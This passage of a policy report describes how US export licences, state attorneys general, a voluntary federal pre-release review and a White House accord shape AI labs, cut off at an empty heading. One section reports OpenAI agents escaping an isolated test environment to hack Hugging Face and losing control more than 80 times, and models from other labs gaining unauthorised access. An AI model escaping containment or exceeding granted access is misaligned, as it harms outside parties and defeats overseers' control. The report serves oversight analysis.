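The US government has restricted exports of AI chips since 2022, long before its June 2026 order against Anthropic's models. Control over chips gives it wider influence, because a company without them can't train a frontier model. Chip licences have affected which suppliers the Emirati company G42 uses, how much it costs Nvidia to sell to China, and how much computing power the Chinese lab Moonshot can rent abroad.

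### How a chip licence works

The exporter applies for the licence, not the AI company that wants the chips. The exporter may be Nvidia, or a cloud company such as Microsoft sending chips to its own data centre abroad. BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, decides whether to grant the licence. For some chips and destinations, it starts from a "presumption of denial", which in practice is close to a ban. For others, it reviews each application on its merits.

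In January 2026 BIS moved Chinese purchases of Nvidia's H200, then its second-best AI chip, from the presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) sets out what the seller must show in return:

- an independent laboratory in the United States will test the chips' performance;
- the computing power shipped to China stays below half of what American customers receive;
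- the sale won't delay American orders or take factory capacity they need;
- the buyer checks its own customers and keeps prohibited parties from using the chips remotely;
- the buyer protects the chips physically;
- a buyer that sells AI as a service won't secretly transfer model weights or let prohibited parties use algorithms trained on the chips.

The supply condition may place little burden on Nvidia. *Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the H200 doesn't compete much with Nvidia's newest chips for American customers, because the two have separate supply chains.

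Several of these conditions concern the buyer, although it isn't the applicant. A Chinese lab can't get the chips unless it gives its customer-checking procedures to its supplier, which passes them to the US government. None of the conditions concerns what a model trained on the chips can do. The rule on weights comes closest, since labs also guard their weights for safety reasons, but it is meant to control who gets the model.

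### G42 chooses a side

G42, based in Abu Dhabi, builds data centres and AI models, including the Arabic-language model Jais. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and a brother of the country's president, so the company's large commercial decisions are usually closely tied to state policy.

G42 used equipment from Huawei and invested in Chinese technology companies. American officials feared that advanced technology sold to G42 would end up in China, and in 2023 they extended the licence requirement for the best chips to the UAE. That December G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. In January 2024 the chairman of the House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider trade restrictions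 on G42. A month later G42's investment fund said it had sold its holdings in China, which had reportedly included shares in ByteDance.

Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024. Microsoft received a minority stake and a board seat for its president, Brad Smith, and G42 agreed to run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud. The two companies also assured the American and Emirati governments, in what they called a binding agreement, that they would develop and deploy AI securely and responsibly. They have not published the agreement.

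Smith sits on G42's board for Microsoft, not the US government. But Microsoft needs American licences for its own data centres in the UAE, so it has a strong reason to make sure that G42 keeps its promises. Washington thus got an American company onto G42's board without buying a share or appointing anyone.

No American law obliged G42 to drop Huawei. It could have kept its Chinese partners and relied on Chinese chips, which were weaker and harder to get in large numbers. It chose the American side, although the American chips took a long time to arrive. In November 2025 the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced that G42 and the Saudi company Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the statement did not spell out. The Middle East Institute's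 *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) raises the idea of publishing these requirements as part of a clearer plan for exports to the Gulf.

Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reports that from July 2026 the UAE government and approved companies, including G42 and its subsidiary Core42, no longer needed a licence to receive advanced chips. The Commerce Department justified the change by citing the UAE's help against Iran, its trade with the United States and its investments there, which the department valued at more than $1 trillion. The department can presumably still withdraw a company's approval, but it no longer has to approve each sale.

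The July rule also promised to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, a state-backed investment firm that G42 helped to found. CNBC reported in *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) that MGX had paid for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a digital currency issued by a company linked to the Trump family. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Lutnick to testify about the rule. Nothing public shows that the payment influenced the rule, and the department gave real strategic reasons for it. But an official with wide discretion over licences can use them to reward almost anything, and outsiders would find it hard to tell what a licence was rewarding.

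### A quarter of Nvidia's licensed sales to China

In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell some weaker AI chips to China in exchange for 15% of the revenue. The Constitution forbids taxes on "Articles exported from any State", and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, doubted that the deal could survive a legal challenge. The Export Control Reform Act also bars the government from charging a fee in connection with a licence application. According to Export Compliance Daily (2025), a BIS official said that the licences didn't mention the payment. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi criticised the deal for signalling to China and American allies that "American national security principles are negotiable for the right fee".

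The charge rose to 25% in December, when Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. This time the administration collected it as an import tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but the January rule requires a laboratory in the United States to test them, and chips imported for testing are taxed at 25% of their value. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) notes that the exemptions for domestic use are so broad that the tariff may fall only on chips bound for re-export.

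The tariff's legal basis is section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. Lawfare, a national security law site, argues that Congress never authorised this charge, because it is meant to raise money from exports. The fee ban and the constitutional clause may apply too, since most of these chips enter the United States only because the government requires the test.

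The administration has some answers. The tariff might apply to a few chips meant for American use, and Nvidia could avoid it by making the chips in the United States. Courts have also tended to defer to presidents on section 232. The Congressional Research Service treats the outcome as uncertain and found no court decision interpreting the fee ban.

A court may never have to decide this, because a company that wants an export licence has little reason to challenge its price. Nvidia is the obvious company to bring a case, but if it won, the government could refuse the licences. Two Nvidia shareholders went to court in Delaware in January 2026, but they asked only to see company records.

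AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the three months to 25 October. A 25% tariff on that would be $600 million, though it may have brought in less if the chips' declared value was below the sale price. The sum is a tiny part of the federal budget, but the US government now earns money when Chinese labs get chips that it restricted because of the danger they posed.

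Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Beijing, which wants its companies to use Chinese chips, then restricted imports, and by November about 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. On 17 November Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it was no longer shipping licensed chips to China.

### The return of Jensen Huang

Nvidia also depended on licences when President Trump took part in choosing its chief executive. Jensen Huang, the company's co-founder, resigned in November 2026 after reports about his personal life, including an alleged affair with a businesswoman whom US officials suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. Huang disputes that she is a Chinese agent, according to PBS News. On 17 November Nvidia's chairman, Harvey Jones, told investors that the company did not intend to bring Huang back.

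Six days later the board unanimously reinstated Huang. Nvidia announced that the board had "received input from senior levels of the United States government" and was therefore confident that his return posed no national security risk. Mollman's *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* cites a Semafor report that Trump joined a board meeting by phone to argue for Huang. A White House spokesman said the president was "totally involved".

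The government had no formal right to a say, since it holds nothing at Nvidia like its golden share in US Steel. The board had good reason to consult officials, because it couldn't judge a suspected foreign intelligence operation by itself. The board also had commercial reasons to want Huang back, and Nvidia's shares rose more than 30% that day. But Trump had gone well beyond answering a security question. He had publicly called for Huang's return for a week, while his administration was deciding what Nvidia could sell abroad and investigating its business practices.

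No report links the reinstatement to any licence. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that Trump said Nvidia should continue its internal investigation into whether it had complied with export controls. The board had already set up a committee of independent directors to oversee trade compliance and national security risks. The outcome matters to nearly every lab because Nvidia sells them chips, but the episode concerned who runs a supplier, not how any lab handles its models.

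### Moonshot and the chips it rents

Until November 2026, a Chinese lab could legally use Nvidia's best chips without importing them by renting servers in another country. *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) describes Moonshot looking for chips at "neoclouds", smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI computing. American law did not then restrict these companies' sales of computing power to Chinese customers.

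A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November closes much of this route. The rule controls the chips in the data centre because BIS had long held that remote use of a cloud service is not an export. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

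The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip speed. An H200 has roughly 15,800, so about 760 of them reach it. Several large Chinese internet companies have each obtained about 10,000 H200s through licensed imports, about 13 times that number. The rule adds together the chips in linked data centres, so an operator can't stay under the limit by spreading a customer's work across several buildings on one network. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions".

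The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States. The same week, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter as saying that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Moonshot may avoid this worst case by finding data centres that obtain licences or stay below the threshold, but it was already short of computing power when it released Kimi K3 in July.

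Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, missed its planned November release of a model with about 3 trillion parameters, and the new rule could push the launch into 2027. The sources attribute part of the existing delay to OpenAI and Anthropic getting better at preventing distillation, so it is hard to tell how much of any slowdown the chip rule will cause. Z.AI has released a smaller model with a new design that it says performs as well as models about three times the size. Scarce chips give labs a strong reason to research more efficient designs.

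Moonshot has no direct way to contest the rule's effect on it, because its landlords and their suppliers need the licences and would be the ones to apply for them or contest a refusal. BIS is accepting public comments until 19 January 2027.

### Partners and speed

The American aims differed from case to case. Washington first wanted G42 to move away from China, and later wanted to reward an ally. With Nvidia, it wanted revenue and the influence that comes from Chinese companies relying on American chips. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the November rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through third countries. Those restrictions exist to limit China's AI development, so delay at Moonshot is an intended result. The UAE wanted computing power,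 and Beijing wanted to depend less on American suppliers.

None of the published conditions requires a lab to test a model for dangerous capabilities, hold one back or strengthen its safeguards. The closest is the promise of responsible AI in Microsoft's agreement with G42, and outsiders can't check what it requires. The November rule also removed the licence category for model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025. The Trump administration had never enforced that category, but it was a standing export rule about models themselves, unlike the order against Anthropic, which was a letter to one company.

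A delay could still affect safety. Moonshot, like DeepSeek, publishes the weights of its models, so users can remove the safeguards. A longer wait for the next model gives hospitals, banks and software companies more time to fix the security flaws it might be used to find. Someone worried about such models could reasonably support the November rule for that reason alone. But a delay could also reduce safety testing, which uses the same scarce chips as training and serving paying customers. A lab that is falling behind will be tempted to cut testing because it earns no money. There is no public evidence yet of either effect at Moonshot.

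American officials could attach safety conditions to chip licences. BIS already asks for a Chinese buyer's customer records and security arrangements, and it could also ask for the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. Chinese labs might refuse, or Beijing might forbid them to answer. G42 would have been easier to persuade, since it had already given up its Chinese suppliers and investments and accepted an American director to get the chips. A specific promise to test its models would have been a small addition, but nothing public suggests that Washington asked for one.

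## OpenAI's restructuring and the attorneys general of Delaware and California

In October 2025 Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, the attorneys general (chief legal officers) of Delaware and California, used their powers under charity law to make OpenAI accept safety conditions. They agreed not to oppose the company's plan to reorganise its business, and in return OpenAI promised that a nonprofit would keep the final say over the safety of its models.

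### Why state officials supervise OpenAI

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity.

A charity's beneficiaries usually can't vote out its directors, so the law has an official represent them. In Delaware, that official is the attorney general. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity", so Jennings, whom Delaware voters elected, was formally negotiating for people worldwide.

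California law makes Bonta primarily responsible for supervising charities and protecting their assets. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), this responsibility covers nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California, as OpenAI does.

In 2019 OpenAI's nonprofit launched a commercial subsidiary to pay for its research, and the subsidiary went on to make ChatGPT. In the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, a coalition of charities valued the nonprofit's assets at more than $300 billion and argued that Bonta could make OpenAI transfer them to other nonprofits. OpenAI replied in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus.

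OpenAI needed to know that neither attorney general would sue to stop the restructuring as a misuse of charitable assets. It wasn't applying for a licence, and it could have rejected their terms by keeping its old structure or defending the new one in court, but a lawsuit over who owned the company would have made it hard to raise money.

### From the first plan to the final one

Until 2025 the nonprofit managed the commercial company directly. Investors' profits were capped, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI had also promised that the nonprofit would govern any AGI the company built.

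In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would own some of the corporation's shares and spend its own money on health care, education and science. Jennings had started her review that October, and she hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the deal. After she and Bonta pressed the company, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

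The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds Class N stock, which gives it the sole right to appoint the directors of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. This stock works much like the US government's golden share in US Steel, except that a charity holds it. The Foundation also received ordinary stock worth about $130 billion, or 26% of the company.

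The Foundation can also remove directors, but so can other stockholders. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the original plan, explains that stockholders can do this with a two-thirds vote, though they can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every ordinary share carries one vote and the Foundation votes against a removal, about 90% of the other shares would have to support it. The Foundation would then choose the replacement.

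The attorneys general secured stricter safeguards than OpenAI had planned. But the Foundation lost much of what it had under the structure before 2025. It no longer manages the company or receives profits above a cap, and its promised control of AGI is now limited to a say over safety and over who sits on the board. Not For Private Gain calls the result a "significant downgrade" from the old structure but a substantial improvement on OpenAI's proposal.

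### The conditions

The Delaware statement and the California memorandum overlap heavily. Their main terms are:

- The Safety and Security Committee stays on the nonprofit's board. It reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models, and it can require changes, including a halt to a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the model out.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings and see the information its directors get.
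- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission. They may not weigh stockholders' financial interests at all.
- Most of the company's directors must be independent, which rules out employees, managers and anyone whose other interests could compromise their judgement.
- Within a year, at least one nonprofit director besides Kolter must stay off the company's board.
- The company must supply the staff, research and models that the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge.
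- The nonprofit must give Bonta 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a reduction in its own Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. Jennings also gets advance notice of significant changes in governance.
- Senior company staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and a committee of the nonprofit's board twice a year. The company must publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission.

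The rule on what directors may consider is the most unusual because it removes the duty to balance profit against public purpose, which Anthropic's directors still have. An OpenAI director who votes to release a risky model to avoid losing customers to a competitor breaches the company's charter.

Some terms have little to do with safety. The memorandum opens with several paragraphs about jobs and tax revenue, and *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) lists OpenAI's promise to remain in California alongside its promises on safety. A state that wants to keep a large employer has a reason to be lenient with it, much as the federal government would if it owned part of the company.

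### Who can enforce them

The memorandum is an agreement between Bonta and the nonprofit. Either side can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the agreement ends only if both consent in writing. Jennings made the commitments a condition of her statement, and as the beneficiaries' representative she can also sue the nonprofit's directors if they neglect their duties. The memorandum gives OpenAI's users and staff no right to enforce it.

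| Condition | Where the duty lies | Who can act on a breach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit appoints the company's directors | The company's charter | The Foundation; the attorneys general | The Foundation may give up its Class N stock |
| Only the mission counts in safety matters | The company's charter | The Foundation, by removing directors | A director's real motive is hard to prove |
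| Committee can halt a release | A contract between the Foundation and the company | The Foundation; the attorneys general, if the committee neglects its duty | The contract isn't public |
| Independent majority on the company's board | The memorandum | Bonta | The board itself decides who is independent |
| Second nonprofit-only director within a year | Both agreements | Either attorney general | It concerns only one seat |
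| 21 days' notice | The memorandum | Bonta | It gives him no veto |

Under these terms, neither attorney general can order OpenAI to hold back a model. They can argue in court that the committee should have done so, but a judge would probably be slow to overrule the committee's technical judgement. If the Foundation decided to surrender control, Bonta would have three weeks' notice to study the plan at the nonprofit's expense, but he would also have to persuade a court to stop it.

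The memorandum also doesn't define "safety and security". A decision to release a model that can write cyberattacks clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether a defence contract does. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI whether the committee reviewed the company's agreement with the Pentagon.

### Critics who wanted stronger terms

Public Citizen, a consumer group, had urged both attorneys general to reject the restructuring. Its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argued that OpenAI had plainly been operating as a for-profit business since at least November 2023, whatever its legal form. Its co-president, Robert Weissman, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Experts and advocates quoted in San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*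 saw many ways the company could end up making the decisions.

Critics' best evidence is that almost the same people sit on the boards of the nonprofit and the company. Directors who must put humanity first on one board and also weigh investors' interests on the other may struggle to keep the two roles apart. To address this, the memorandum provides for annual training on directors' duties, given by the company's compliance chief and outside lawyers. A deputy general counsel at OpenAI's commercial operating company even signed the memorandum on the nonprofit's behalf.

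Not For Private Gain also raises a concern about the Foundation's financial interests. The Foundation has a 26% stake and gets extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The company was worth about $500 billion at the time, so a tenfold rise would value it at around $5 trillion, ignoring any new shares. The committee that can stop a release therefore belongs to an organisation that profits if the company grows very fast.

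Jennings answered that the terms resulted from "a long and intensive negotiation" and require safety to come first. Bonta said his office had secured concessions to ensure that charitable assets were used for their intended purpose. The officials had a fair point that the realistic alternative was a long lawsuit they might lose, and that OpenAI's first plan would have left them with almost no oversight of the business.

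### Whether the committee has used its power

Kolter testified in the spring of 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said the committee had formally asked twice for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more data had delayed models on many other occasions, and that it had met no pushback. Weissman did not have evidence of real control this strong when he called that control illusory. But Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that outsiders do not know when or why the committee stepped in. The committee has had its powers since September 2024, so the delays may have had nothing to do with the October 2025 conditions.

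In July 2026, during internal testing, OpenAI's AI agents escaped an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents carried out more than 17,000 actions over a weekend. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that the tests did not need to stop. After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. OpenAI learned that its models were behind the attack only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

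A power to halt releases could not have prevented this, because the company hadn't released the models. But the committee's remit also covers development, and it could have required closer monitoring of the tests if it had known about the warning signs. No public evidence shows whether anyone told the committee. OpenAI has since said the committee is overseeing its investigation.

The committee may lack the capacity to find such problems itself. Its members are part-time directors. In September, Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to give away money. The memorandum entitles it to ask for such staff.

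The committee's power to go beyond OpenAI's own thresholds has become more important because the company has let its safety framework fall behind its models. OpenAI had said it would update the framework before any model reached the "critical" level of danger, but by September 2026 it had rated its Astra model critical for hacking ability without updating the framework. It paused some of Astra's training and testing and promised new safeguards, but it is not known whether the committee asked for the pause.

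On 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline, OpenAI appointed a second nonprofit-only director, Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the deal's first year. The review also criticises the fact that Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, runs a company that is an OpenAI partner. Under the memorandum, the company's board decides whether such ties compromise a director's independence.

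### What the officials have done since

Both attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in response to the Hugging Face attack. Bonta opened a formal investigation and, at the end of September, served his subpoena, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Jennings's department had served its own by early November, according to Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026).

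On 16 November Bonta sued the Foundation and the company. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of putting growth ahead of safety. It alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If this is true, the regular meetings promised in the memorandum had not given Bonta the information he wanted.

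The complaint's cover cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which would also apply to a lab with no charity behind it. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. Such an order could change how the company trains and tests models more than anything in the 2025 agreements. The memorandum doesn't prevent this, because it expressly preserves both sides' rights in other litigation.

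OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). His objection is partly fair, since models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, though Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's case the most serious. Pusateri also said that OpenAI had published detailed technical reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards.

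### Musk's lawsuit and the share listing

Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now runs a competitor, argued that OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit origins. Michigan Public (2026) reports that he sought up to $150 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft for the Foundation, the removal of Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the break-up of the for-profit business. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk's donations were unconditional, so there was no charitable trust to enforce.

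On 18 May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed (Fortune, 2026). Neither decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise to its donors, so the verdict is not an endorsement of the restructuring. It leaves the attorneys general best placed to hold OpenAI to its charitable purpose.

A stock market listing could make that harder. OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June, and days later 42 state attorneys general were investigating its record on user safety, data and child protection, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026). A commentary in Fortune (2026) urged the Securities and Exchange Commission to pause the listing or attach conditions to it until OpenAI explains the risks of its governance, including what its charter means by safety and security decisions.

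The Foundation would keep control of OpenAI after a listing for as long as it holds its Class N stock. But selling new shares would dilute its 26% stake, making it easier for other stockholders to reach the two-thirds they need to remove a director. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the committee's contract will remain in force after the listing.

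## Pre-release review and the White House Accord

The attorneys general of Delaware and California put OpenAI's promises into documents they can take to court. During 2026 the leading American labs made looser promises to federal officials. They agreed to let the government test new models before release, and in September six companies signed a one-page accord on safety controls. Both arrangements are voluntary, so no law punishes a company simply for declining.

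Declining can still hurt a lab. The administration that asks for early access to a model also decides on the lab's export licences and defence contracts, and on whether to investigate it. Officials don't need to make threats if a lab suspects that refusing will count against it in those decisions. By the summer labs had good reason to suspect this, because the Commerce Department had issued an order against Anthropic's models and later warned that it could restrict the models of labs that didn't cooperate.

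Granting early access delays a lab's release by a few weeks, which it can plan for. Refusing might cause no delay, or it might lead to an order when customers are already using the model, as happened to Anthropic three days after launch. A cautious chief executive might well accept the certain delay even if an order seemed unlikely.

### The government's testing centre

The first of these arrangements dates from the Biden administration, which set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after their public release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In May 2026 the centre announced further testing agreements, and JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government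 Vetting Before Public Launch* reported that every major American frontier developer had by then formally agreed to vetting.

Congress has never given the centre permanent legal authority, so the centre can't demand a model or block a release, and a future commerce secretary could reorganise it again. But it is in the same department as the bureau that issues export orders, and the bureau's head cited the centre's work when Congress questioned the order against Fable 5. Test results that a lab hands over voluntarily could later support an order against the lab.

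### The order of 2 June

President Trump planned to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May. He postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects", reportedly after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The version he signed on 2 June was narrower.

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), applies to "covered frontier models". Classified tests of hacking ability set the threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet it. A model that was useless for hacking but very good at designing pathogens would not be covered.

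A participating developer can ask officials whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Officials help choose those partners.

The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model, not when the public does. If a lab planned to give a model to banks and software companies on 1 October and to everyone on 1 November, officials could start testing on 1 September. The order does not limit how long the partners may have a model before its public release.

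The order attaches no penalty to declining, and it states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. This gives labs limited protection, because it only stops officials from treating the order itself as the source of a licensing power. Another clause preserves every power that agencies already have. As WSGR Data Advisor (2026) pointed out, the disclaimer doesn't deal with export controls, and a model that the NSA has designated for its hacking ability is a strong candidate for them. A lab that asks whether its model is covered may therefore strengthen the case for restricting it.

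The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a lab couldn't sue officials for breaking it if they kept a model for 60 days instead of 30. The lab could release the model anyway, but it wouldn't know how officials would react.

Taking part has other drawbacks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) predicts that officials will ask more probing questions about a model's design, training data and safety tests, and warns that a federal store of such details would be a target for spies. It adds that the scheme will miss models it was meant to catch if major developers decline to take part or if the review is too short to find the dangers.

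The leading labs welcomed the order. Anthropic called it "an important step in strengthening America's leadership in AI", and OpenAI and Google made similar statements (Fortune, 2026). Within days, OpenAI said it would comply (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). The law firm Taft suggests in a briefing for businesses, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, that taking part may become an industry norm.

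### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework, but labs were releasing new models before it was ready. Coleman (2026) writes in *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* that an ad-hoc review regime formed between June and August.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 shows how this worked for a lab that cooperated. In June the government asked OpenAI to limit the launch, and the company released the models only to vetted partners. In July the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could offer its most powerful models widely. The order sets out a similar sequence, with trusted partners first and the public later, but it lets the developer choose the date of a public release.

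Anthropic had at least received a letter that cited legal powers and that a court could have examined. A company that receives only a request has nothing to appeal. A private request to one company also doesn't fit OpenAI's public position on how such rules should be made. On the day Trump signed the order, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said they should come from "democratic institutions" with expert advice and broad consultation.

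In early July, officials and companies were negotiating benchmarks, timelines and who could have access to new models, according to a Financial Times report relayed in The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (2026). Near the end of the month, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed among the open questions whether the framework was truly voluntary.

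Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline and presented it to the large companies at the White House on 4 August. Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before that day. Those who attended accepted the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026), but the administration would not publish which models it covered, the thresholds or the list of trusted partners. Forlini (2026) reported that only a select group of companies would know the details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that the framework was still unpublished in September.

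There is a reasonable case for keeping part of it secret. The threshold depends on classified tests of hacking ability, and publishing them would show adversaries what American agencies consider dangerous and let developers train a model to score just below the threshold. But these reasons don't apply to the timetable or the criteria for choosing partners, which are also secret.

Secrecy is hardest on companies that weren't at the meeting. A small developer can't tell whether its model is covered or what it would be agreeing to. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that officials largely left out open-source developers, and that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wants the text published. Leaving these developers out is also odd on safety grounds. Nobody can recall a model after its weights are published, so an early review would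 matter more for it than for a model that a company can switch off.

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. He also asks whether the framework stops labs from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction would matter a good deal to the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests American models before release.

Calling this scheme licensing is partly right. Licensing lets officials block a release, and in June OpenAI behaved as though they could. But an applicant for an ordinary licence can usually read the criteria and challenge a refusal, and a lab under this scheme may be able to do neither. A lab can also legally release a model without approval, which a licence applicant can't do, though no leading lab is publicly known to have tried.

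### What six companies signed in September

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI, came from the industry. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. He discussed it with House Speaker Mike Johnson, who sat beside him at a state dinner for China's president in September. He then spoke to Jensen Huang of Nvidia and circulated a draft before a White House lunch on 29 September. Huang and administration officials reportedly helped shape the text, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

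Trump signed it with Zuckerberg, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, which SpaceX owns. More than 30 people attended the lunch. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos were among them, but their companies didn't sign.

The accord is fewer than 400 words long. According to the text in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company promises four layers of controls, and all six agree to meet regularly to update their standards. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and set the first dates.

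| Promise | Date set in December | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Controls that monitor models in training and in use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and stop them hacking other systems | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | What the minimum is |
| An internal team to check that the controls work | 31 December 2026 | Its size and its independence from managers |
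| An outside auditor or evaluator | Hired by 31 December 2026 | When it must finish, and who sees the results |
| An independent committee of the board to receive the reports | Companies "will aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 | What happens if it doesn't meet |

The wording of the last promise comes from the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) confirms in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary.

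### Who chooses the auditors

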